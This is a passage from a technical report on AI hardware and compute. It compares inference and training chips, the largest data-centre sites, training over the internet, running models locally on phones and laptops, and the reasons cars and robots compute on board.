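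The training chip can do about 1,900 operations for every byte it reads from main memory, compared with 1,200 for the inference chip. Training can use the extra operations because it applies each weight to thousands of word-pieces at once, whereas a model writing answers reuses its weights far less.

The inference chip has three times as much on-chip memory, mainly for the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier word-pieces in a conversation. The model reads this cache every time it produces a new word-piece. Vahdat writes that the chip can keep a model's "active working set" entirely on the chip. That can't include all the weights of a large model, because 100 billion weights at 8 bits each take up 100 gigabytes, and the chip's 384 megabytes is less than half a percent of that. But 1,024 chips together have about 390 gigabytes of on-chip memory.

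The two networks also suit different patterns of data exchange. A 3D torus connects each chip to six neighbours in a grid whose edges wrap around. In a grid of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, data may need up to 16 hops to reach its destination (4 + 4 + 8), because the farthest chip is halfway around each dimension. Gupta and Mugazambi say the torus works well for training, where most exchanges are between neighbours.

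Many large language models are now mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and send each word-piece to only a few of them. Any chip may then need to send data to any other. The Boardfly network layout connects each board of four chips directly to the other seven boards in its group and joins the groups through optical switches, so data crosses a 1,024-chip system in at most seven hops.

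Customers can use either of Google's chips for both training and inference, despite the labels. Gupta and Mugazambi say both "support the full AI lifecycle", and the inference version's peak speed is only 20 percent lower. Google also intends the inference version for part of training. After a model has learned from text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take more chip time than updating the weights.

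Nvidia has moved towards separate inference hardware by acquiring the technology and staff of Groq, a start-up. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* values the deal at $20 billion. Nvidia presented the design of its Groq 3 LPX at the 2026 Hot Chips conference and says a rack of the chips is already in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

The purpose is to give each user faster responses. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* lists the combined memory bandwidth of a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs as 64 terabytes per second. At that bandwidth, a model that reads 40 gigabytes of weights for each word-piece could produce at most 1,600 word-pieces per second for a single user, and fewer in practice. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI and other leading developers are evaluating Groq and Cerebras chips for uses such as live voice conversation, where people notice even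 a short delay.

Groq's chips read model weights from on-chip memory, which is much faster than external memory but holds very little. They are data-centre products, but their small memory makes them a poor choice for training. The first chip had about 230 megabytes, so running a 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits per weight would take more than 300 chips. Training the same model at 16 bytes per weight would take almost 5,000, not counting the memory needed for intermediate results.

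### Measuring more than raw speed

Chips with similar arithmetic ratings can differ widely in inference capacity. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that, on this index, Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the estimated capacity of the older H100 for running agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps), although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times faster.

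Memory probably explains much of the difference. A model that takes up 500 gigabytes leaves eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes between them, with about 17 gigabytes per chip for users' key-value caches. The same model leaves a rack of 72 GB300s, which has over 20 terabytes, with about 280 gigabytes per chip, 16 times as much. The rack can therefore serve many more long conversations at once and use each weight it reads for all of them. The links between chips also matter. On Epoch AI's index, a chip in a linked group of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a chip of the same generation in a group of eight.

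Capacity also depends on how long users are willing to wait. Nexithon Technologies cites an MLCommons test in which a 72-GPU Rubin system handled 1,536 requests at once and produced about 48,900 word-pieces per second. Each user received 32 per second, and some waited more than nine seconds for their answer to begin. With five requests at a time, each user received 161 per second and nearly all answers began within a fifth of a second, but total output fell to about 800 word-pieces per second.

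A data centre can produce more with the same chips by changing how it stores earlier results. The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius tested an eight-GPU server on coding sessions. The server produced 3.7 times as much with shared flash storage for intermediate results as with the GPUs' own memory alone. WEKA sells such storage, so it had a reason to choose a test that showed the benefit. Reusing results is still a plausible explanation for the gain, because without the extra storage, 60 percent of the work of processing users' input repeated calculations from earlier in the same session.

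Li applies the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and finds that total capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The index and these totals come from models of performance, not measurements of every chip in use.

### The largest sites

Epoch AI compares whole data centres in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the 8-bit speed of one H100. The unit is useful for training but leaves out the advantages in memory and links that the new index includes.

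Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, compare one of China's largest AI sites with the world's largest. They estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated on 27 November 2026, puts the Tennessee site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would give it about 18 times the capacity of Huawei's site rather than 14.

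The Horinger estimate is fairly rough. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images, counted the cooling units on each building, and estimated how much heat the units could remove and so how much power the computers could draw. They judged which buildings were running from blurred fan blades and water vapour above the cooling towers. They could not see the chips, so they inferred which models were installed from Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and installation. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equal to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older ones. Their 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so Colossus 2 could have 10 to 41 times Horinger's capacity.

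Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Chinese site cost $6.4 billion and that its computers draw 170 megawatts. It projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. The leading sites are growing much faster. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

A site's size limits how large a training run it could host, but actual runs may be much smaller. SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 2, but Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection use them too, and some of the capacity presumably goes to inference.

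### Linking data centres

A company can also spread one run across several sites. According to Transformer's article, finding five gigawatts of power in one place is harder than dividing the demand between several counties or states. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicts that developers will build individual sites of several gigawatts before they resort to this.

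Data parallelism suits the long links between sites because each site can hold complete copies of the model and needs to exchange gradients only once per update. The more frequent exchanges within each copy stay inside one building. Sending 140 gigabytes in a second takes 1.1 terabits per second, and a single pair of optical fibres can carry many times that. Gupta and Mugazambi say Google's software can already combine more than a million TPUs in one training cluster, which is more than any single network of the kind they describe can connect.

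### Training over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes linked corporate data centres from community projects that train models over the internet with no central point of control. Members of community projects have much slower connections. At 20 megabits per second, typical of a modest home uplink, sending 140 gigabytes of gradients takes about 15.5 hours. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model released in 2024, needed about 235,000 updates, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Sending 140 gigabytes for each update over the home connection would take more than 400 years.

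Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* gives a much smaller gap, with internet links about 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data centre. Pluralis develops training over the internet commercially, and its range is presumably based on better connections than a slow home uplink.

Federated learning avoids most of these exchanges because each device makes several updates on its own data before sending anything to the server, which combines the results. Google has used it to train next-word suggestions for its phone keyboard. That model has about 1.4 million weights, so a phone could upload its changes in a few seconds. The 70-billion-weight model is about 50,000 times larger.

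DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, applies the same idea to language models. Each participant trains a full copy for up to 500 steps before sharing its accumulated changes. In the researchers' tests, this reduced the model's performance only slightly. At 500 steps per exchange, 235,000 updates would require 470 exchanges, and the total upload time over the home connection above would fall from four centuries to ten months. Sending the changes as 4-bit numbers would cut that to about 11 weeks. Other methods send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round, or send one part of the model while the computer trains another.

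These savings reduce the quality of training. Epoch AI notes that going from one participant to eight had about the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If that pattern continued, 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a data centre to reach the same result. Nobody has tested the method near that scale, and Epoch AI presents the figure as a naive extrapolation.

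DiLoCo also does not reduce the memory each participant needs. Each must still hold a full copy of the model, at 16 bytes per weight. For INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet, that comes to 160 gigabytes, twice the memory of an H100. The project used up to 14 servers at a time, each with eight H100s. The servers typically trained for 38 minutes and then spent seven minutes exchanging results.

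Pluralis instead divides the model's layers between participants, so nobody has to hold the whole model. Wide layers make this easier. A layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs does 16.8 million multiplications per word-piece but passes on only 4,096 numbers. Doubling the width quadruples the multiplications but only doubles the numbers to send. Pluralis also compresses those numbers by up to 100 times, and it has trained a model with 8 billion weights over the internet.

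INTELLECT-1 used about 6 × 10²² FLOP to learn from a trillion word-pieces. Epoch AI puts it among the three largest runs that had trained a model from scratch over the internet by the end of 2025. The other two trained Pluralis's 8-billion-weight model and Nous Research's 40-billion-weight Consilience. The largest of the three runs used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the estimate for a leading model such as xAI's Grok 4. A fourth project, on the Templar network, was then training a 72-billion-weight model. Templar's computing speed was equivalent to about 1,500 H100s at a typical level of use, compared with almost 1.5 million at Colossus 2.

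Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute. Participants can generate attempts with weights that are several updates out of date, so they don't have to stop for every exchange, and they don't need memory for gradients or optimiser state. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect combined the output of more than 800 machines to train a 32-billion-weight model further. The machines that generated attempts did four times as much computing as those that updated the weights. But Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the model's larger successor, centrally.

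### How far internet training could grow

Epoch AI doubts that training runs conducted over the internet will catch up with the leading models this decade. The compute used in the largest internet runs grew about 20-fold per year between 2020 and 2025, compared with fivefold for the leading models. Internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but Epoch AI expects a shortage of participants' hardware to become a bigger obstacle than bandwidth.

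Epoch AI uses two comparisons to estimate how much hardware a decentralised training network could attract. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers simulate proteins on their own computers, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. A hundred days at that speed would provide about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4. The computers that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, which it says would pay for a one-gigawatt data centre that could carry out a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP run. Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, and that with longer training they could support runs 50 to 5,000 times larger.

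Both comparisons probably overstate how large internet training runs could become. Folding@home's volunteers worked on separate simulations and didn't have to exchange gradients. Bitcoin pays its participants directly for their computing, while a training network would first have to earn money from the model. Even so, a 50-fold increase would take internet runs to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to matter for the training-compute thresholds above which some laws impose duties on developers.

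All of these projections assume that participants have GPUs, many of them in data centres. Phones together have a great deal of computing power, but each has very little memory. If an app could use 4 gigabytes on each phone, one copy of the 70-billion-weight model would have to be split across 280 phones. A thousand copies would need 280,000 phones, and each copy would process 4,000 of the 4 million word-pieces in an update.

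A phone sustaining a trillion operations per second would finish its share of the arithmetic in six seconds. Over a 20-megabit uplink, it would then need about 50 seconds to pass intermediate results along the chain in both directions, and another 200 seconds to send its gradients. It would spend about 2 percent of the time calculating. Low-communication methods and compression could shorten the exchanges considerably, but phones also overheat, run down their batteries and lose their connections. If each phone had a 1 percent chance of dropping out in a given hour, a chain of 280 would have only a 6 percent chance of staying intact for that hour, so the software would need spare phones ready to take over. Epoch AI considers unreliable participants a solvable engineering problem, but its examples are networks of GPUs.

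## What phones and laptops can run

A language model with 4 billion weights needs about 64 gigabytes of memory during training, but only 2 gigabytes to run once its developer has quantised the weights to 4 bits. A recent phone can spare that much. How well the model works on the phone depends mostly on the size of the phone's memory and how fast the chip can read it.

### The memory limit and the speed limit

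A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight to give bytes. At 4 bits each, 4 billion weights take up 2 billion bytes. The model also needs memory for its key-value cache, and the phone's operating system and other apps need some too. *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reports tests on an iPhone 17 Pro in which a model with 2.6 billion weights peaked at 2.3 gigabytes, although the weights alone need only about 1.3. Models with 9 billion weights peaked at 6.9 gigabytes, which leaves little for anything else on a phone with 12 gigabytes of memory.

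The second limit is how fast the chip can read from memory. A language model writes one word-piece at a time, and each depends on the ones before it. A phone's on-chip memory can't hold this model's 2 gigabytes of weights, so the chip must reread them all from main memory for every word-piece. Its maximum speed is therefore the memory bandwidth divided by the bytes of weights read per word-piece. A phone that reads 77 gigabytes per second can produce at most about 38 word-pieces per second (77 ÷ 2). Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *On-Device LLMs in 2026* puts phones' bandwidth at 50 to 90 gigabytes per second, which gives a maximum of 25 to 45 word-pieces per second, depending on the phone.

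The chip's arithmetic speed is a much looser limit. Each word-piece takes about 8 billion operations, so a phone chip rated at 35 TOPS could in principle do the arithmetic for more than 4,000 word-pieces per second. Doubling its TOPS would barely change how fast the model writes. It would help more with reading a long prompt, because the chip has all the prompt's word-pieces from the start and can use each weight for many of them at once.

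The table applies the formula to two models at 4 bits per weight. The figures for the iPhone, the Mac Studio and the B200 come from *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025). The figures for the other two machines come from their makers' specifications.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Most word-pieces per second, 4 billion weights | Most word-pieces per second, 70 billion weights |
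|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 8 GB | 60 | 30 | Does not fit |
| MacBook Air (M4) | 16 GB in the basic version | 120 | 60 | Does not fit |
| Mac Studio (M4 Max) | 128 GB | 546 | 273 | 16 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming GPU | 32 GB | 1,792 | 896 | Does not fit |
| Nvidia B200 data-centre GPU | 192 GB | 8,000 | 4,000 | 229 |

Real speeds are lower. Nanbeige4.2-3B, one of the best small models in Artificial Analysis's tests, has roughly 3 billion weights. With a memory bandwidth of 77 gigabytes per second, it could in theory generate about 50 word-pieces per second, but it generated 14 per second on the iPhone 17 Pro.

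### Batching

Data centres get much more out of each memory read by batching, which means working on many users' requests at once. A B200 running the 70-billion-weight model for one person reads 35 gigabytes to produce a single word-piece. If 64 people are waiting, the chip can read each weight once and use it for all 64. Each person still gets at most 229 word-pieces per second, but the total rises to as much as 14,600. The total stops rising when the chip can't do the arithmetic fast enough or when reading everyone's key-value caches takes too long.

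Batching also saves energy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion weights on a B200, first with one request at a time and then with 64 at once. Power rose from 255 to 883 watts, but energy per request fell from 6,449 to 548 joules. Across three models, batching raised the number of correct answers per joule by 11 to 20 times.

A phone or laptop usually handles one request from one user at a time, so it can't share memory reads between requests. It could combine requests from several apps, but that only helps when they arrive together.

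### Distillation and mixtures of experts

Since a phone can hold and read only a few billion weights, developers try to get more ability out of each one. In distillation, they train a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's probabilities as well as its final choice. If the teacher gives "cat" a 60 percent chance of coming next, "dog" 30 percent and "car" almost none, the student learns something about all three words from one example. Developers can also have the teacher write out worked answers and train the student on them.

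In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used answers from its large reasoning model R1 to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights. Epoch AI lists this version's score as 62 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 47 percent for Alibaba's own version. Both versions have the same number of weights, so they face the same memory and speed limits.

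A mixture-of-experts model can run faster than a model of the same size that uses all its weights, but it needs as much memory. For each word-piece, the chip reads only the weights of the few sub-networks in use, called the active parameters. All the weights still have to be in memory because the next word-piece may need different ones. LFM2.5-8B-A1B has about 8 billion weights, of which about 1 billion are active. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up 4 gigabytes, but the chip reads only half a gigabyte per word-piece. With memory that delivers 77 gigabytes per second, this raises the maximum speed from 19 word-pieces per second to 154. In Artificial Analysis's tests, the model processed a 1,024-piece prompt and generated a 256-piece answer in 5.7 seconds, while the two 9-billion-weight models that use all their weights took more than 25 seconds.

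Researchers disagree somewhat about whether a mixture of experts suits personal devices. Saad-Falcon and Narayan argue in *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, their later retrospective on their work, that the design suits servers better. A server with many users keeps nearly every expert busy, while on a laptop most experts sit unused in memory. They expect future local models to use all their weights. But they also describe local machines as having plenty of memory and little bandwidth, and a mixture of experts uses extra memory to save bandwidth. The best local model in their study was a mixture of experts. Their objection seems stronger for phones, which are short of both memory and bandwidth, than for a desktop with 128 gigabytes of memory.

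### Models on today's phones

Phone makers build in models of about the size these limits suggest. According to Dubach's *On-Device AI Models Will Be The New Reason to Upgrade Your Phone*, Google's Gemini Nano began with 1.8 billion weights and its second version had 3.25 billion, or about 1.6 gigabytes at 4 bits. Samsung's Galaxy S26 comes with a Gemini model that runs on the phone. Apple has its own on-device model for routine work. According to the website AI World, Apple pairs it with a mixture-of-experts model on its servers, a system it calls Private Cloud Compute, for work the phone can't do.

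Owners can also install other small models. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis scored 41 of them, all at 4 bits or fewer, on following instructions, using software tools, recalling facts, answering science questions and solving mathematics problems. Thirty-three of them ran on the iPhone 17 Pro. Nanbeige4.2-3B and LFM2.5-2.6B shared the top average score of 63 out of 100. Nanbeige4.2-3B got 96 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems and 67 percent on the GPQA Diamond science questions.

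In the tests behind these scores, models could use up to 16,000 word-pieces per answer, and a reasoning model uses most of them for working before it replies. At 14 word-pieces per second, Nanbeige4.2-3B would take about 19 minutes to write an answer of that length. When Artificial Analysis limited each answer to what the phone could write in a minute, Nanbeige4.2-3B's score fell from 63 to 18. LFM2.5-8B-A1B came first under that limit with 47, because its small number of active parameters let it finish more of its answers.

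Small models also know few facts. The best of those tested on the iPhone answered 15 percent of one set of factual questions correctly. Small models do badly at long tasks too. Artificial Analysis left out its usual tests of multi-step work because small models rarely finish them and score close to zero.

### How many questions a local model can answer

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon and colleagues, first posted in November 2025 and since revised) is the largest attempt to measure how much ordinary AI use could move to local machines. The researchers, from Stanford University and the cloud company Together AI, tested more than 20 local models on about a million single-turn questions, each consisting of one prompt and one answer. They counted a model as local if it had at most 20 billion active parameters.

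Half the questions were real ChatGPT prompts from a collection called WildChat. These have no answer key, so another language model compared each reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run). A reply that won or tied counted as a success. The other half had reference answers. Most of these were reasoning problems from a set called NaturalReasoning, and the rest came from two smaller multiple-choice tests.

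| Test set | Questions | Best cloud model | GPT-OSS-120B, the best local model | At least one local model succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 500,000 | 89.5% | 88.9% | 97.8% |
| NaturalReasoning | 500,000 | 82.9% | 64.9% | 88.3% |
| MMLU Pro | 12,000 | 87.4% | 80.4% | 92.4% |
| SuperGPQA | 26,500 | 66.5% | 51.5% | 77.0% |

The headline result is that local models can answer 88.7 percent of the questions. A question counts as answered if any of the local models got it right, so matching that figure in practice would require a selector that always picks a right model, which nobody has. Luck also raises the score when there are many models. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, so if 20 models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real models do much better than guessing and tend to make the same mistakes, so luck explains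 only part of the result, but it is a reason to distrust a best-of-20 score.

Taking the best of many models also explains why the local group outscores the best cloud model on all four sets. The local group gets credit for a question if any of its models succeeds, while each cloud figure is the score of a single model, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge this selection effect. Compared individually, GPT-OSS-120B averages 71 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 80 percent.

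The 88.7 percent figure has two further problems. It closely matches an unweighted average of the four sets, so the multiple-choice tests appear to count for half of it while supplying less than 4 percent of the questions. An appendix to the paper also puts the share of NaturalReasoning problems that at least one local model solved at 63.0 percent instead of 88.3. The lower figure would reduce the overall result to about 83 percent.

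The score of each year's best single local model is a better guide to what one machine can do. It rose from 23.2 percent in 2023 to 48.7 in 2024 and 71.3 in 2025. The models did improve, but part of the gain comes from using a bigger computer. The 2023 model, Mixtral-8x7B, fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The 2025 model, GPT-OSS-120B, has about 120 billion weights, which need 60 gigabytes at 4 bits, and the researchers ran it on a Mac with 128. The 2023 score may also be too low. The paper's table lists the base version of Mixtral, which had not been trained to follow instructions. If the researchers tested that version, it would have done badly on chat for reasons unrelated to its size.

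Models that fit on ordinary laptops scored lower. Qwen3-14B, which needs 7 gigabytes at 4 bits, averaged 60.0 percent. Qwen3-8B averaged 57.5 percent, and Qwen3-4B, which is about the right size for a phone, averaged 49.6. Quantisation lowers these scores a little. On SuperGPQA, reducing Qwen3-14B from 16 bits to 4 lowered its score from 54.5 to 49.0 percent and cut its energy use to less than a third. The 4-bit version still scored slightly higher than Qwen3-4B at 16 bits, which takes up more memory. For a given amount of memory, a larger model at fewer bits looks like the better choice.

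The type of question matters at least as much as model size. GPT-OSS-120B did almost as well as the best cloud model on chat but was 18 points behind on NaturalReasoning. Local models as a group handled more than 93 percent of questions in creative fields but only about 60 percent in architecture and engineering.

### Energy on a Mac, a phone and a server

"Intelligence per watt" is a model's accuracy divided by the average power the chip draws. It rose by a factor of 5.3 between 2023 and 2025 for the best local model on the best local hardware. Accuracy rose by a factor of 3.1 and power fell by a factor of 1.7, from an implied 293 watts to 171, so most of the gain came from better models.

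The researchers also ran identical models on the Mac's M4 Max chip and an Nvidia B200, one request at a time. Accuracy was the same on both chips, but the B200 delivered 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt, only because it drew less power, about 250 watts against the M4 Max's 350. It also finished sooner, so its accuracy per joule was between 1.6 and 2.3 times as high.

The Mac's 350 watts is surprisingly high. Another table in the paper gives 240 watts for the same chip running a 4-bit model, and Saad-Falcon and Narayan later said local machines have power budgets in the tens of watts. At 240 watts, the Mac would roughly match the B200 on accuracy per watt.

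But a data centre would use a B200 to serve many people at once if it could, so combining the paper's separate measurements gives a fairer comparison. With 64 requests at once, the B200 gets about 28 times as many correct answers per joule as the Mac with Qwen3-8B, and about 31 times as many with GPT-OSS-120B. If the Mac really draws 240 watts, the Qwen3-8B figure falls to about 19. Counting the data centre's cooling, networks and other equipment, which these measurements leave out, would narrow the gap but is unlikely to close it. Running a model locally therefore probably uses more energy than running the same model on a busy server.

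The appendix also has results for the iPhone 16 Pro, whose A18 Pro chip reads memory at 60 gigabytes per second. All three machines in the table below ran Qwen3-4B at 4 bits, one question at a time.

| Machine | Accuracy | Power | Time per question | Energy per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 38.0% | 9.5 W | 36.8 seconds | 350 J |
| Mac (M4 Max) | 44.5% | 240 W | 3.5 seconds | 840 J |
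| Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada workstation GPU | 44.5% | 220 W | 2.5 seconds | 550 J |

The phone took about ten times as long as the Mac, close to the nine-fold difference in their memory bandwidth. Saad-Falcon and colleagues emphasise that the phone achieved seven times as much accuracy per watt, but that measure favours slow chips because it doesn't include how long an answer takes. Per joule, the phone's advantage over the Mac is only about twofold. At 350 joules per question, a 14 watt-hour phone battery would run out after roughly 140 questions.

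The phone results deserve some caution. The paper also reports running Qwen3-4B on the iPhone at 16 bits, although the weights alone would fill all 8 gigabytes of the phone's memory. In another experiment, attributed by AI World to Yan and Ding, only models with fewer than 4 billion weights ran on powerful phones, and they took over 30 seconds to produce output, compared with less than 10 seconds from the cloud.

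### Dividing the work between device and cloud

A router is software that decides which model should answer each question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated one handling a day's traffic of 80.2 million questions. It could send each question to one of four small models on M4 Max chips or to Qwen3-235B on an Nvidia H200 data-centre GPU that handled 16 requests at a time. A perfect router kept 80.7 percent of the questions on the local machines. This used 80.4 percent less energy and cost 73.8 percent less than sending every question to the large model. A router that chose correctly 80 percent of the time cut energy use by 64.3 percent.

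The last figure is exactly 80 percent of the perfect router's saving, which means the simulated router makes only one kind of mistake. It sometimes sends an easy question to the cloud, losing a possible saving, but it never leaves a hard question with a small model that gets it wrong. Real routers make both mistakes. AI World cites a 2024 study by Ding and colleagues in which a router sent up to 40 percent fewer questions to the large model with no measurable loss of quality. That is about half the reduction the simulation assumes is possible.

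The savings come from using smaller models, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge, not from moving them to people's own machines. A cloud company could run the same four models on its own servers, and would probably save more energy than the local machines do because it could batch the requests. The simulation is a good argument for small models, but the argument for putting them on devices has to rest on privacy, working offline, faster responses or who pays for the electricity.

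The local and cloud models can also share a single task. In Minions, an earlier project by the same group, a cloud model breaks a question about a long document into simple subtasks. The local model works through short sections of the document in parallel, and the cloud model combines the results. On tests such as questions about company accounts, this kept 97.9 percent of the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o and cut the cost by a factor of 5.7. A simpler version, in which the two models exchange messages, kept 87.9 percent and cut the cost by a factor of 30.4.

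Agents are harder to move to local machines. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried 245 multi-step tasks, 165 from GAIA, a test of general assistants that can use tools, and 80 that involved working in a computer's command line. MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight model, completed 14.2 percent of the GAIA tasks on the Mac and 16.4 percent on a server with eight H100s. It completed 37.5 percent of the command-line tasks on the Mac and 39.7 percent on the server. The Mac took about 11 times as long and used two to three times as much energy.

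This comparison shows that compressing a model to fit on a Mac reduces its accuracy only slightly. It doesn't measure how far that model trails the best cloud models, because the researchers ran only open-weight models in both places. They call the experiment a sanity check. Saad-Falcon and Narayan later wrote that chat and simple retrieval are nearly solved locally, but that cloud models are still better at coding and tasks in a web browser. Agent work also makes the memory problem worse, since a long task fills the key-value cache with everything the agent has read and done.

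### How far local models lag behind

Another way to measure the gap is by how long ago the best model in the world performed as well as a given model does now. In August 2025 Epoch AI measured this lag for models that run on a single top gaming GPU. The average lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU Pro, 6.3 on an index that combines several tests, and 12.4 on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The longer lag on LM Arena fits Epoch AI's warning that developers of small models often tune them for particular benchmarks, so the gap in everyday use may be wider.

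A gaming GPU can run much larger models than a phone can. Epoch AI assumed an Nvidia RTX 5090 with 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with about 40 billion weights at 4 bits after allowing 6.6 gigabytes for a short key-value cache and 2 for other software. The card reads memory more than 20 times as fast as a phone and can draw 575 watts, compared with about 10 for a phone running a model. A 40-billion-weight model could write about 80 word-pieces per second on the card. The same model would not fit on a phone, and would write fewer than four per second if it did. Long answers reduce the size of model the card can hold, because the cache takes up more memory. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 word-pieces per answer, which would expand the cache to 15 gigabytes and leave room for only about 25 billion weights.

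There are few estimates of how long phone models take to match larger models. The investor Tomasz Tunguz gives a figure of 23 months (Tunguz (2026), in *Pocket Power*), the time from the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 to the release of Gemma 4 E4B, a Google phone model that matched GPT-4o on a coding benchmark. This is weak evidence because it relies on a single benchmark, which is old enough that small models may have trained on similar problems.

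A newer comparison suggests that models on phones trail the best models by up to 18 months on science questions. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis tested a version of Qwen3.5 9B that runs on the iPhone 17 Pro, and it scored 79 percent on GPQA Diamond. The best models reached that level around February 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. However, Artificial Analysis allowed up to 16,000 word-pieces per answer. The iPhone could write at most about 17 per second with a model this size stored at 4 bits per weight, so the longest answers would take at least a quarter of an hour. The lag must be longer for answers within a minute. It can't be estimated for long agent tasks, because the scores are too close to zero.

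When open-weight models of any size are counted, they are much closer to the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, up from its October 2025 estimate of three months. This method treats an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is clearly better, and under a stricter test the gap is six months. Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger, because open models do worse on private tests that developers can't prepare for, and because the leading companies don't release all their best models.

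Few people could run these open-weight models at home. The highest-scoring one in the May data, Kimi K2.6, has about a trillion weights, which take up about 500 gigabytes when stored at 4 bits each. It needs a server with several data-centre GPUs, although anyone who can rent such a server can use the model.

The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026, gives six to seven months for finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The leading open-weight model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

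Two governments tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and got broadly similar results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the model four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability, down from the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open-weight models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 in cyber capability and one from December 2025 overall, which implies lags of four and six months.

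Even a model six months behind the best models can do serious damage. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 analysed security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had made public but not yet sent to users. It turned the fixes for six releases into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for about $1,000 each. Such a model is too large for a phone or an ordinary laptop, but smaller models have so far reached similar scores on general tests within a year or two. This limits how long rules on training can keep an ability out of wide use.

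## Chips for cars, robots and industrial machines

A car's own computer has to run every model the car needs for driving, because the car may have to brake before a data centre could reply. Many robots and factory machines have the same constraint, whereas a phone can send hard questions to a data centre. Chips for cars, robots and factory machines are often larger than phone chips, and many have to meet safety standards that phone chips do not, because a fault could injure someone.

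### Why these machines compute locally

A car travelling at 110 km/h covers about 3 metres in 100 milliseconds. If it had to send its camera images to a data centre and wait that long for a reply, it would start braking about 3 metres later. Braking from this speed takes about 58 metres on a dry road, so a car that would otherwise have stopped just short of an obstacle would hit it at about 25 km/h.

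Lost connections are a bigger problem than average delay. Engineers can design around a delay that is always 100 milliseconds, for example by making the car brake earlier. But if the signal disappears for five seconds in a tunnel, a car moving at 108 km/h travels 150 metres without instructions.

Cameras also produce too much data to send. An 8-megapixel camera that takes 30 images a second, at 12 bits per pixel, produces 2.9 gigabits per second. NVIDIA's Orin car computer accepts up to 90 gigabits per second from its cameras, according to *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits*. That is 4,500 times what a 20-megabit-per-second uplink can carry. Compression greatly reduces the amount of data, but it takes time and discards detail.

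Factories have similar reasons, and *爱芯元智发布256TOPS边端芯片* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication RFID世界网, also lists data privacy and the price of bandwidth. A plant with 64 cameras that each send 4 megabits per second would upload 2.8 terabytes a day, much of it showing nothing of interest.

### From camera to steering command

Before a car using Nvidia's Orin chip can turn a camera frame into a steering command, the camera must send the frame to the chip row by row over a cable. According to Nvidia's specifications, Orin's 16 camera ports average 5.6 gigabits per second each, so an 8-megapixel frame takes an estimated 17 milliseconds to arrive.

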